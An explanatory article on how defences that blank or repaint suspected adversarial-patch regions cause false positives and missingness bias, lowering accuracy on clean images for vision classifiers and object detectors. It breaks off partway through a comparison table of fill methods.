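# False positives and feature removal in defences against adversarial patches: why cutting out image regions can harm performance on clean images

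## What does a region-removing defence do, and where can it go wrong?

An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image, often a printed sticker, whose pixels an attacker chooses freely to make a computer vision model err. A region-removing defence blanks, blurs or repaints parts of the image before the model processes it, so that the patch never reaches the model intact. Such defences protect image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, and object detectors, which find and label each object in an image. Most images that a deployed system receives will be clean, meaning they contain no patch. Anything the defence removes from a clean image is ordinary content, and the model sometimes needs that content to give the right answer.

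### The attack, and why it invites removal

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown et al., 2017) demonstrated the attack with a photograph of a banana on a table. VGG16, a standard image classifier at the time, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers put the patch, printed as a sticker, on the table and took the photograph again, VGG16 labelled it "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in plain view. Most earlier attacks had changed every pixel by an amount too small to notice, whereas this one visibly replaced part of the image. The researchers trained the patch on many images, at random positions, sizes and rotations, so that the same patch would work in scenes the attacker had never seen.

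Adversarial patches can attack object detectors in two ways, which *DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) calls hiding attacks and creating attacks. In a hiding attack, the patch makes the detector miss something real, such as a person wearing the patch on a shirt. In a creating attack, the patch makes the detector report an object that does not exist.

A short formula captures what the attacker can and cannot do. In the notation of Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, with one symbol renamed, it is:

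x' = r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ z

Here x is the clean image, x' is the attacked image, and z is any content the attacker chooses. The mask r is a grid with the same width and height as the image, with 0 inside the patch and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The attacked image keeps the original pixels where r is 1 and takes pixels from z where r is 0. The attacker may put the zeros anywhere, up to a limit on their area. *CertMask* (2025), a more recent defence, uses the same model of the attack but sets r to 1 inside the patch. A common test allows a square that covers 2% of the image, or about 32 pixels on a side in a 224 by 224 image.

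The formula also shows why removal is appealing. If the defender knew r, multiplying the attacked image by it would give r ⊙ x' = r ⊙ x, which no longer contains the patch z. This works however well the attacker designed the patch, and in the 2% test the defender keeps 98% of the original image. Removal doesn't work against an attack that spreads faint changes over every pixel, because there is no region to cut out.

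The defender does not know r and has to estimate it. The set of pixels that a defence removes is its mask. If the mask misses part of the patch, some of the attacker's pixels get through. If it extends past the edge of the patch, it also removes false positives, which are clean pixels flagged as adversarial. On a clean image r is 1 everywhere, so every flagged pixel is a false positive.

### Two designs

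One type of defence looks for the suspicious region of an image and removes it. *PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) is one example, built for both classifiers and object detectors. Suppose it receives the photograph of the banana and the toaster sticker.

1. **Flagging.** A patch detector, a separate neural network, estimates for each pixel the probability that nobody has tampered with it. A threshold of 0.5 turns these probabilities into a mask. Because the network occasionally misses pixels at the border of a patch, the defence then enlarges the mask by a few pixels on every side.
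2. **Removing.** The defence replaces everything under the mask with a fill, in this case the mean pixel value of the dataset. The sticker becomes a flat, dull shape on the table.
3. **Classifying.** The edited photograph goes to the classifier, which nobody has retrained or modified. With luck it sees a banana, a table and a blank area, and answers "banana".

Even when all goes well, enlarging the flagged region removes a thin rim of the table along with the sticker. Xu and colleagues accepted that small loss because a few leftover pixels of the patch can still affect the answer.

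A system that protects an object detector by removing image regions contains two detectors. The patch detector is part of the defence and classifies pixels as adversarial or not. The object detector is the model being protected, and it finds people, cars and other objects. Either detector can be wrong while the other is right.

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes locating a patch and then masking or repainting it as one prevailing approach. Detectors use different cues to find patches, including sharp changes in brightness, high local randomness and features learned from example patches. Defences also differ in how they fill the flagged area. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) blurs the suspect pixels. *PatchBlock* (2026), designed for small devices with little computing power, applies dimensionality reduction, which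 compresses the area and discards some of its information. Ma and colleagues use a generative model to redraw the whole picture, then copy the redrawn version into the flagged areas only. "Removal" can therefore mean anything from covering an area with a black rectangle to filling it with plausible new content, but in every case the model no longer receives the original pixels under the mask.

The other design works without locating the patch. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a picture of a dog with an added patch that makes the classifier answer "cat". The defence makes many copies of the picture and covers a different area in each, using masks large enough and close enough together that at least one must hide the whole patch. The classifier still answers "cat" for most copies, because they contain the patch, but will probably answer "dog" for the copy with the patch covered. The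 defence treats this disagreement as a sign of an attack and uses a second round of masking to choose between the answers. On a clean picture of a dog, the classifier usually gives the same answer for every copy, and the defence returns that answer.

This design needs an estimate of the patch size, since a mask that is too small gives no guarantee. It has no patch detector, so it cannot mistake a coat or a shop sign for a patch, as *PatchZero* can. But it covers harmless content in every clean image, and it depends on a classifier that can recognise partly covered objects.

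### What the scores measure

Clean accuracy, which some papers call benign performance, is the share of clean images that the model gets right with the defence switched on. Comparing it with the undefended model's accuracy on the same images shows how much the defence reduces accuracy when nobody is attacking.

Robust accuracy is the share of images that the defended model gets right under a stated attack, and it depends on which attack is used. In the 2022 tests by Xu and colleagues on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, patches covering 2% of the image cut an undefended classifier's accuracy to 14.4%. *PatchZero* raised it to 75.6% when the attack took no account of the patch detector, but only to 55.5% against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence.

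Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a proof exists that no patch within stated limits can change the classifier's correct answer, so it does not depend on which attack is used. Xiang and colleagues reported 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet in 2021, for one square patch covering 2% of the pixels and placed anywhere in the image. Of the remaining images, the classifier gets some wrong even without an attack. For others the proof fails, but a real attack might fail too, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

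The usual score for object detectors is average precision (AP, or mAP when averaged over classes), which combines the share of objects the detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

Papers sometimes define these terms differently. *Concept-Based Masking* computes robust accuracy only over images on which the attack had already succeeded, so the undefended model scores 0% by construction. Its clean figure of 97.9% is how often the defended model matches the original model's prediction, which may itself have been wrong, so it is not comparable with the 83.9% that Xiang and colleagues report.

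### Two separate failures

In this example, a camera above a pedestrian crossing feeds an object detector that should report people and vehicles. No patch is in view. A woman in a boldly patterned coat waits at the kerb, a van is passing, and a strip of sky shows above the roofs.

The patch detector flags the coat, which is a false positive. How bad this error seems depends on whether one counts pixels, regions or images. If the coat covers 20,000 of the image's one million pixels, the detector has wrongly flagged 2% of the pixels, one region, or one image out of one.

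Next the defence fills the coat with grey. The object detector receives a head and a pair of shoes with a grey block between them, and it no longer detects a person. Removing the region has changed the model's output, which is a different failure from the false positive. In this example the false positive led to the missed pedestrian, but either failure can happen without the other.

Suppose the patch detector had flagged a piece of the sky. The fill would replace pale blue with pale grey, and the object detector would very likely still report the woman and the van. This would still be a false positive, but it would not change the score. *False Positives Matter* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) shows more troubling examples from street scenes, in which existing defences erased human faces and shop windows without affecting pedestrian detection.

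Now suppose the woman really is wearing an adversarial patch and the patch detector outlines it perfectly. Even without a false positive, removing the patch leaves a hole in the middle of her coat, because the patch hid what was underneath and the defence cannot recover it. If the mask is slightly too large, it removes more of the coat as well. Whether the object detector finds her depends on what remains visible.

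Xu and colleagues tested this case by using the true outline of each patch as the mask, which no real defender would have. On RESISC-45, a set of aerial and satellite photographs, accuracy was 92.9% on clean images and 87.8% on images attacked with patches that covered 9% of the area. In an object detection test on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of everyday photographs, AP fell from 49.2% to 43.0%. On ImageNet, with patches that covered only 2% of the area, the loss was 0.2 percentage points. Patch size probably explains part of the difference between these losses, but the datasets and models also changed. The patch detector cannot have caused any of the losses, because it was not used. Xu and colleagues also illustrate a failure of this kind, in which the patch lands on the main object in the scene, the defence finds it correctly, and the model still gets the answer wrong.

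Both failures can also occur together, as they did with the coat. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences, partly with printed patches in front of a phone camera. PAD, a 2024 defence, found and removed the patches, but it was also prone to flagging people as patches, and the object detector then made wrong predictions. Among the defences compared, the one that located patches most accurately was not the one that protected the object detector best, which suggests that protection depends on more than locating the patch.

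### Why a false positive costs more here than in an alarm

Ma and colleagues distinguish defences that only raise an alarm from those that "purify" the image and pass it on. If an alarm-only system had flagged the patterned coat, an operator could have opened the photograph, seen a coat and dismissed the alert. False alarms waste time, and enough of them will teach people to ignore the system, but they leave the photograph intact.

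A region-removing defence passes on an edited picture. Unless someone keeps the original, anything the defence removed, such as a coat, is lost for every later use, including uses unrelated to the object detector. A recording with the faces painted out does not help anyone identify a witness, even if the system counted every pedestrian correctly. Jing and colleagues call this outcome unacceptable for practical applications. The object detector also receives a grey block with no indication that the defence put it there.

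Researchers accept this risk because alarms also have a serious weakness. Xiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can trigger the alarm every time, forcing the model to abstain. That may be tolerable where a person can take over. A fully driverless car has no one to take over, so it has to act on the model's answer from the edited image, even when the defence has painted over a pedestrian.

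## Why do patch detectors mistake clean content for an attack?

A patch detector looks for a cue, meaning a measurable property that known patches tend to have, such as dense texture or a strong effect on the classifier's answer. It has to infer tampering this way because a photograph doesn't record it. Clean objects can have the same property, and the detector then flags them too. Which clean objects it flags depends on the cue.

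### Influence on the prediction

Digital Watermarking (DW), which Jamie Hayes proposed in 2018, is the plainest case. It starts from the fact that a patch cannot change a classifier's answer without having a large influence on it. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, describe how it works. The defence first computes a saliency map, which gives each pixel the value

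|∂L / ∂x|

where x is the brightness of the pixel and L is the classifier's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is. A large value means that a small change to the pixel would change the loss a lot. DW then finds unusually dense clusters of large values and masks them.

In the photograph of the banana and the toaster sticker, the classifier outputs "toaster" because of the sticker, so the saliency map's large values cluster there. DW covers the sticker and leaves the banana in view. Without the sticker, the classifier outputs "banana" because of the banana, so the large values cluster on the banana and DW covers it. The saliency map correctly finds the most influential region in both cases, but on a clean image that region is usually the object itself, so the defence removes what the classifier needs.

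Hayes tested DW on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet images with the classifier VGG19, and clean accuracy fell by 12 percentage points. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, repeated the test with Inception v3 on all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. Clean accuracy fell from 75.61% to 52.77%, a loss of 22.8 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the sampling error of a 12-point drop on 400 images is only about two points. The different classifiers may explain it, as may differences in implementation. The second figure deserves more weight because it rests on far more images.

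Surprisingly, the defended classifier in the re-run was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Its accuracy was 67.70% with patches covering about 2% of the image, 15 points higher than on clean images, and still 66.19% and 64.57% with patches covering 3% and 4%. Naseer and colleagues had placed the patches near the border of each image, where they were least likely to cover the main object. A patch there draws the mask away from the object, which the mask would otherwise cover.

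Even DW's accuracy under attack depended on the attacker ignoring the defence. Chiang and colleagues found that VGG19 with DW was 56% accurate against patches of 42 by 42 pixels. When they designed the patches to account for DW, by calculating the attack as if the masking step left the image unchanged, accuracy fell to 13%.

*Concept-Based Masking*, from October 2025, also targets whatever influences the classifier most. It breaks the classifier's internal activations for each class into "concepts", recurring visual elements such as a church spire. It ranks the concepts by their Sobol index, the share of the variation in the classifier's output that each one accounts for. For a new image, the defence takes the top m concepts of the predicted class and blurs the n% of pixels where each is most active. With the recommended settings of m = 2 and n = 5, it blurs at most 10% of the pixels.

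At no point does this method decide whether the image contains a patch. It blurs the most influential pixels of a clean photograph as well, so it has the same weakness as DW. The measured loss is much smaller, though. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the clean score of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 99.8% to 97.9%. (Because this score counts agreement with the undefended model, the starting figure should be 100%, and the paper does not explain why it is lower.)

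The loss on clean images grows with the amount of blurring. With five concepts and n = 10%, the clean score was 91.2%, and the researchers say that using four or more concepts suppresses regions that the class depends on. Blurring less weakens the defence. With two concepts and n = 1%, the clean score was 99.6%, but the defence recovered only 52% to 62% of the images on which the attack had succeeded.

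Concept-based masking therefore reduces the harm to performance on clean images but does not eliminate it. It alters few pixels, and its blur leaves coarse shapes visible. The test was also easy, because a partial view is more often enough to choose between ten classes than between 1,000. Testing the method on the full ImageNet, with the same classifier used for DW, would show how much of the improvement comes from the method itself.

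### Busy texture

Other defences ignore the classifier and examine only the pixels. Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS), the defence that Naseer and colleagues were proposing when they re-tested DW, uses the sharp changes in brightness that patches usually contain. Its gradient is a different quantity from DW's. It measures how fast the image changes from one pixel to the next, across (a) and down (b):

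‖∇x(a, b)‖ = √((∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)²)

LGS rescales these values within each image so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, and calls the result g. It divides the image into overlapping windows of 15 by 15 pixels and keeps g only in windows where its average exceeds 0.1. It then multiplies each pixel by 1 − λg, where the smoothing factor λ sets the strength and λg is capped at 1. At λ = 2.3, the strongest setting in the paper, any pixel with g above about 0.43 turns black if it is in a window that passed the 0.1 threshold.

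Fences, lettering, branches and brickwork all have steep gradients. *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows an example in which LGS suppressed the edge lines in a scene but left a natural-looking patch intact. The windows were added to LGS because smoothing every steep gradient would reduce accuracy on clean images. This design assumes that the remaining high-gradient areas contribute little to classification, which was only roughly true, since Inception v3 still lost between 3 and 5 points of clean accuracy.

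The rescaling step makes false positives more likely on clean images. Suppose a window of fence has an average gradient of 16, the steepest edge of the fence has a gradient of 40, and a patch elsewhere in the image reaches 200. Taking the smallest gradient as zero, the window scores 16/200 = 0.08, which is below the threshold, so LGS leaves it alone. Without the patch, the fence has the steepest edge in the image, so the unchanged window scores 16/40 = 0.4 and LGS darkens it.

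Jedi, a defence from 2023, measures entropy, the variety of pixel values in a window:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the window's pixels that have value i. A window of one flat colour has 0 bits of entropy, and one divided equally among 16 shades has 4 bits. The two texture cues flag slightly different content. A window on a zebra crossing, half black and half white, has very steep gradients but only 1 bit of entropy, whereas gravel, foliage and crowds score high on both.

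*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes two stages in Jedi. A sliding window finds spots of high entropy, and then an autoencoder (a neural network that compresses an image and rebuilds it) completes the shape of the patch from those spots. *SpaNN* (2025) gives pseudo-code for a version of Jedi that only raises an alarm, using a threshold that depends on the image's entropy map and on statistics from clean images. A scene much busier than those clean images can therefore exceed the threshold with no patch in it. The autoencoder may then enlarge the error by joining scattered spots of gravel into one solid area, although this risk is inferred from the design, not measured.

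Jing and colleagues blame complicated backgrounds for Jedi's unstable results in their tests. They were promoting a competing defence, but their explanation is consistent with the formula. There is still a good reason to use entropy. Zheng and colleagues argue that it is hard to evade, because reducing a patch's entropy also weakens the attack. A cue based on gradients is easier to evade, because the attacker can make the patch smoother.

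### Regions that do not fit the rest of the image

A sticker has nothing to do with the wall behind it, and PAD tries to exploit this. It slides a window over the image and calculates the mutual information between the window and each of its neighbours above, below, left and right:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

This is how much knowing neighbour B reduces the uncertainty about window A. The window's heat value is the average of this amount over its neighbours.

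The paper's explanation contradicts its formulas. In the explanation, patches share little information with their surroundings, which should give them low heat values. But the formulas discard the lowest values and keep the highest, so they favour windows that share a lot. *PatchBlock*, which also uses mutual information, reports abnormally high values where patches are. One possible reason is that mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the window. A flat piece of sky has zero entropy, so it scores zero however well it matches the sky next to it, while a window full of varied pixels can score high. If so, both defences are partly measuring busy texture again, and gravel and foliage will trigger them too.

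PAD's second cue is how much each pixel changes when the image is saved again as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail. An area from a different source often changes by a different amount from the rest of the image. The same should be true of a harmless logo or time stamp that software has added to a clean video frame. Jing and colleagues found this cue less useful for printed patches, because the camera records the patch and the scene together.

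PAD adds the two heat maps with equal weight and keeps the hottest fifth of the pixels. Jing and colleagues chose a relative threshold because heat values vary so much between scenes that a fixed one would miss some patches and flag harmless areas. But even a clean image has a hottest fifth, so PAD depends on later steps to discard these candidates. It first erases small isolated spots. Then the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network, outlines the regions of the image, and PAD blacks out every region that is more than half covered by hot pixels.

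PAD removes little from a clean image if the hot pixels are scattered, as Jing and colleagues say they usually are, but it removes a whole object if they gather on it. For example, if the network outlines a person who fills 10,000 pixels, 5,100 of them hot, PAD blacks out all 10,000, including 4,900 that neither cue flagged. This may be why PAD flagged people as patches in the phone-camera tests by Zheng and colleagues, since a person in patterned clothes is both textured and easy to outline. Zheng and colleagues also found that PAD's masks covered large areas of background in images that did contain a patch.

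*PatchBlock* (2026) also ranks parts of an image against each other. It cuts the image into chunks 50 pixels on a side, calculates their mutual information with neighbouring chunks, and passes the results to an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that repeatedly split the data in two. A chunk that ends up alone after only a few splits is unusual and gets a high anomaly score. *PatchBlock* treats a fixed share of the chunks, those with the highest scores, as suspect. The paper recommends c = 1%. Its printed algorithm selects the top (1 − c) × n of n chunks, which would be 99% of them, but presumably the top 1% was intended.

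Some chunk always ranks as the most unusual, whether or not the image contains a patch. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a window that moves 10 pixels at a time produces 324 overlapping chunks. The top 1% is about three chunks, each covering 5% of the picture. In a photograph of a boat on calm water, the most unusual chunks probably contain the boat. *PatchBlock* then compresses the top-ranked chunks, keeping 85% to 90% of their information. This removes less than painting them black, but it alters clean images too.

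NutNet, a defence from 2024, compares the image with what clean images usually look like. It relies on an autoencoder trained only on clean images, which learns to rebuild ordinary content well and should rebuild a patch badly. In its simplest form, this kind of test calculates an error for each region,

e = ‖x − x̂‖²

where x is the original region and x̂ is the rebuilt one, and flags regions with a large error. Zheng and colleagues group NutNet with the defences that use a generative model to find content outside the distribution of clean images. Any such test can confuse "unfamiliar" with "adversarial". If the training images came from dry summer streets, then snow, a carnival float or a newly painted mural could all produce large errors. The cue works only as well as the training images represent the place where the camera will hang.

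### Networks trained on known patches

A designer can train a neural network to recognise patches from many examples instead of writing a rule. SAC (Segment and Complete) and *PatchZero* both do this with a segmentation network, which labels every pixel. Xu and colleagues trained *PatchZero* on an equal mix of attacked and clean images. Training on the clean images penalises the network for flagging ordinary content, and in their own test on clean aerial photographs, it flagged very few pixels.

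That result applies to photographs like those used in training. The network learns whatever separates the training patches from the backgrounds, which Xu and colleagues describe as texture and colour. A shop front covered in saturated posters may look more like the patches than the backgrounds, so the network may mistake it for a patch.

Jing and colleagues illustrate this kind of error with SAC on APRICOT, a set of 1,011 photographs of real scenes with printed patches. SAC had been trained on these photographs with accurate patch outlines. In the examples shown, it masked most of the patch areas but also many other regions. These examples come from the developers of a rival defence, so they aren't reliable evidence of how often the error occurs.

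Xu and colleagues also report the opposite error, in which *PatchZero* missed a patch whose texture resembled the background. Both errors occur because a patch and clean content, such as a wall, can look alike, and no choice of threshold fixes both.

### How the threshold trades one error for the other

Suppose a defence divides each image into 100 regions, gives each a suspicion score, and removes every region that scores above a threshold. Clean regions score 30 on average and patches score 60, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies to any cue for which the scores of clean regions and patches overlap.

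| Threshold | Patches caught | Clean regions flagged per 100 | Clean images with at least one flagged region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 0.1 | 13% |
| 50 | 84% | 2.3 | 90% |
| 45 | 93% | 6.7 | 99.9% |
| 40 | 98% | 15.9 | nearly all |

Lowering the threshold from 50 to 40 catches another 14 patches in every 100, but it also raises the number of clean regions flagged in each image from about 2 to about 16. Each further step down catches fewer additional patches and removes more clean content, because the threshold moves from the tail of the clean distribution towards its middle.

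At a threshold of 50, only 2.3% of clean regions are false positives, but 90% of clean images would contain at least one if regions were independent. In real photographs, neighbouring regions resemble each other, so false positives cluster. Fewer images would then be affected, but each would lose more of its content. A photograph of a gravel path might lose most of the path, while a photograph of the sky loses nothing.

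### Why natural-looking patches make this worse

Attackers can also increase false positives by making patches that score lower. Some train generative models to produce patches that resemble ordinary pictures, such as a dog or a cartoon, but still mislead the object detector. If this lowers the average patch score in the example from 60 to 45, a threshold of 50 catches only 31% of patches. To catch 84% again, the defender has to lower the threshold to 35. The defence then flags 31 of every 100 clean regions instead of 2, even though the clean images have not changed.

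Many researchers thought that natural-looking patches evade detection because they contain less fine, high-frequency detail. Zheng and colleagues compared the frequency content of five kinds of patch, two of them natural-looking, and found little difference. They then measured the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares sets of images using features extracted by a neural network. The three ordinary kinds were fairly close to each other, and the natural-looking kinds were further away. They concluded that natural-looking patches are hard to detect because of their data distribution. Training a detector on noisy, colourful patches teaches it little about a patch that looks like a dog.

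In tests by Jing and colleagues, SAC located every noise-like patch, but for five of the six natural-looking designs it located fewer than 2% of the patches. Lowering SAC's threshold might not help much if the network scores these patches the same as ordinary objects.

Natural-looking patches were much weaker attacks than the others in the tests by Zheng and colleagues. With no defence in place, the average precision for people was 71% and 73% under the two natural-looking attacks, against 34% to 44% under the other three. A defender who lowers the threshold to catch natural-looking patches therefore accepts more damage to clean images in order to stop patches that do less harm.

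### Patches combined with natural noise

Clean images in use may also differ from those in a test because of camera noise. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, studied patches and noise together. They used 2,000 clean images and 20,000 patched ones, made with ten different patches, from each of two collections, ImageNet and COCO. They trained simple classifiers to decide whether a whole image contained a patch, using features from two neural networks, VGG16 and a vision transformer. They trained on 60% of the images and tested on the rest, adding three kinds of artificial noise to the test images only.

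The best combination correctly classified 99.3% of COCO images and 99.0% of ImageNet images when the patches were ones used in training. Noise made only a modest difference. For one of the more robust classifiers, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 95.9% on COCO and from 97.9% to 94.9% on ImageNet.

New patches lowered scores far more. The researchers trained on one patch at a time and tested on the other nine. The best combination for this task had scored about 97% on familiar patches, but averaged 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet with new ones. Adding noise lowered these averages by another 5 to 6 points. These results support Kumar and Agarwal's warning that near-perfect scores on familiar patches can give a false sense of security.

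The study is less informative about false positives, because accuracy falls both when a detector misses a patch and when it flags a clean image. A drop of 3 points could come entirely from either kind of error. The classifiers also used features from large neural networks, so defences that rely on simpler cues may not tolerate noise as well. Impulse noise, for example, turns scattered pixels into sharp specks, which raise the pixel gradients that LGS measures and the entropy that Jedi measures in clean images as well as attacked ones.

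## Why does removing a region change the model's answer?

Covering the woman's coat with grey, as in the earlier example, removes evidence of a person and adds a flat block with sharp edges, which the object detector processes like any other part of the image. Missingness bias refers to errors caused by how the removed area looks rather than by the loss of what was there.

The two causes need different remedies. A better fill can reduce missingness bias, but no fill can recover what the coat looked like.

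### Lost evidence

The amount of evidence a mask removes depends on its location. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) tested this by masking 12.5% of each image in different places. In all but one combination of model and dataset, masking the regions that contributed most to the task reduced accuracy more than masking random regions.

The same study masked regions linked to shortcuts, which are features that tend to appear with the right answer in the training images without being part of it, such as a ruler beside a skin lesion. Masking them did less harm, and accuracy often stayed the same or improved. A false positive on such a region could therefore raise accuracy on clean images.

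The exception was a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, on ISIC2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs. Masking random regions harmed its performance at least as much as masking the important ones, which is hard to explain by lost evidence alone. According to the study, masking can itself cause a distribution shift, meaning that the masked images no longer resemble the ones the model was trained on.

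### Evidence that the fill adds

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of this shift in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They were studying tools that explain a model's answer by removing parts of the image, but a patch defence performs the same operation. They took 10,000 ImageNet photographs, divided each into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and removed more and more of them. They painted the removed squares black for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and left them out of the input for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size.

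They removed the squares in three orders: at random, most salient first, and least salient first. A saliency map from a standard ResNet-50 set the order for both models, so both were tested with the same squares removed.

With half of each image removed at random, ResNet-50 gave a few unrelated answers far too often, including "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a photograph covered in black squares looks a little like. The answers from ViT-S stayed spread across the classes. In one example, a photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 answered "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were missing, while ViT-S answered "flatworm" or "sea slug".

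Removing the least salient squares first is the most informative order, because those squares tend to contain background and losing them should rarely change the answer. ResNet-50 still changed its answers quickly, while ViT-S mostly kept its original answers even with large parts of the image gone. By the time a quarter of the image was missing, ResNet-50's answers were largely unrelated to what the photograph showed.

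In another test, closer to the pedestrian crossing example, Jain and colleagues trained models to list the objects in 21,634 COCO photographs containing people. They then removed the people, except for any area that overlapped another object. ResNet-50's list of the other objects changed more than ViT-S's did. So if a defence wrongly covers the woman in the coat, the model may also miss the van beside her, even though none of the van is covered.

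The bias is probably larger in the main test than it would be in many defences, partly because the test removes small, scattered squares. The bias was weaker when the researchers removed much larger squares, and most patch defences aim to remove one compact area. Xu and colleagues measured a loss of only 0.2 points with exact masks on ImageNet, which is consistent with this. Local Gradients Smoothing is more exposed to the bias because it can darken busy areas all over an image.

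The other feature is that Jain and colleagues trained their models with only random crops and mirror images, so ResNet-50 had not been trained on images with artificial holes.

### Why a transformer can leave a region out

A convolutional network slides small filters across a grid of pixels. Every position in the grid needs a value, and the network processes black pixels like any others. Edge-detecting filters respond strongly where a black square meets the photograph, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns. A grid of black squares produces many straight lines and corners, as a real crossword does.

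A vision transformer first cuts the image into squares and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also records the square's position. Its later layers compare the tokens with one another and can process any number of them, so a programmer can remove a region by deleting its tokens before those layers run. The remaining tokens keep their positions, and the deletion creates no black area or artificial edge.

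ViT-S and ResNet-50 differed both in their design and in how the squares were removed, so Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with black squares. It was much less biased than ResNet-50, but more biased than when they dropped its tokens. The transformer design therefore helps even when a defence paints the region black.

Dropping tokens works as a defence only if the protected model is a transformer and the defender can change how the model runs. It is also coarse, because each token must be kept or dropped whole. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers exactly four tokens of 16 by 16 if it lines up with the grid. If it is offset from the grid horizontally and vertically, it touches nine, and the defence has to drop 2,304 pixels to remove the patch's 1,024.

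### Leaving a region out of a convolutional network

*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) introduces layer masking, which achieves a similar effect without retraining the network. Layer masking carries the mask through the network along with the image. Before each filter runs, the method fills a narrow strip just inside the hole with averages of the neighbouring visible values, so the filter does not meet a sudden edge. After each layer, it marks as hidden any output that depends only on hidden values.

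Near the end, a network such as ResNet-50 averages its features over the whole image. Layer masking corrects this average for the missing area:

h_m(x, m) = h(x ⊙ m) / h(m)

Here x is the grid of features, m is 1 where the image is visible and 0 where it is hidden, and h takes the average over all positions. If a quarter of the grid is hidden, h(m) is 0.75, and dividing by 0.75 stops the empty quarter from pulling the average toward zero.

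With this method, ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy on ImageNet even after losing up to half of each image in random 16 by 16 squares. Balasubramanian and Feizi also compared it with filling the removed regions with black or with grey, the mean colour of ImageNet. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy averaged over the full range from nothing removed to everything removed. "Segments" are irregular areas outlined by the Quickshift algorithm.

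| Removed from the image | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small squares, random order | 18.1% | 24.0% | 57.7% |
| Small squares, most salient first | 34.0% | 37.4% | 48.4% |
| Segments, most salient first | 12.4% | 13.7% | 15.9% |
| Segments, least salient first | 76.7% | 78.7% | 80.6% |

In each row, all three methods remove the same content, so the differences within a row come from how the model handles the removed region. For random squares, accuracy is more than three times as high with layer masking as with a black fill, so most of the damage came from the fill. For segments removed in order of importance, layer masking raises accuracy by only 3.5 points, because the first segments removed contain much of the object and hardly any evidence is left for a better method to use.

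When squares of the image were blacked out, removing them at random did more harm than removing the most salient ones first. If lost evidence were the only cause, removing the most salient squares first would do more harm, as it does with layer masking. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that the most salient squares are adjacent and form one solid hole, while random squares form something like a maze.

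A better fill therefore gains little when a patch detector wrongly flags a whole coat, a case like the segments rows, but the fill matters a great deal when the detector flags specks of gravel all over a path, a case like the first row. Balasubramanian and Feizi suggest that patch defences could benefit from better masking, though layer masking requires access to the model's internal layers.

### The colour and the shape of the hole

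A hole can also push the model towards a particular wrong answer. When Balasubramanian and Feizi covered the main object in ImageNet photographs with black, ResNet-50 often labelled a prairie grouse as a black grouse. It also labelled bee-eaters, which are colourful birds, as kites or vultures. The model still had evidence of a bird from the background, and it used the black fill as the bird's colour.

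The shape of the hole can also reveal the class. A black, sunglasses-shaped hole in the middle of a face is strong evidence of sunglasses. To measure this effect, the researchers cut each mask into quarters and moved every quarter to the opposite corner. The mask kept its area and colour, but its shape no longer matched the object. The change also usually exposed parts of the object, which should raise accuracy. For sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy rose much less with black or grey masks than with layer masking, because the intact outline had already been helping the model. For some classes, such as T-shirts, accuracy was higher with the object fully covered than after the quarters were moved.

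This matters for a defence such as PAD, which leaves a person-shaped hole when it wrongly blacks out a person. An object detector might still report a person there, so the score would not reflect the loss of the person's face and clothes.

### Which fill works best inside a defence?

Jain and colleagues found much the same bias whether they filled removed regions with black, the mean colour of the dataset, one random colour for each image, or a random colour for each pixel. Blurring reduced the bias, but partly because it doesn't remove everything. The researchers could still roughly tell what a photograph showed after blurring all of it. This helps when a defence wrongly flags a coat in a clean image, because the coat keeps its general shape and colour, but it is a risk on an attacked image, where some of the patch's influence may survive.

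In the table above, grey was slightly better than black, but in 2025 Zheng and colleagues compared fills across nine defences for object detectors and found that black protected better than a mid-grey. The two studies used different models and tasks, and only Zheng and colleagues tested images with adversarial patches, so there is no reason to expect one colour to be best everywhere.

Zheng and colleagues also tried inpainting, which fills a hole with content that continues or imitates its surroundings. Inpainting helped some defences but not others. They concluded that the choice of fill has no substantial effect and that the result depends mostly on the rest of the defence. In their view, the aim is to remove the patch, so slow methods that try to restore the original pixels are unnecessary.

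Jing and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2026. They changed only the fill in their own defence, SATED, which finds patches with a multimodal language model. They compared black fill, Navier-Stokes inpainting (a classical method that continues lines of equal brightness inwards from the edge of the hole) and repainting by a large generative image model. The table gives the mAP on images attacked with five different patches.

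| Patch | Black | Navier-Stokes | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBJ | 89.9% | 88.8% | 91.4% |
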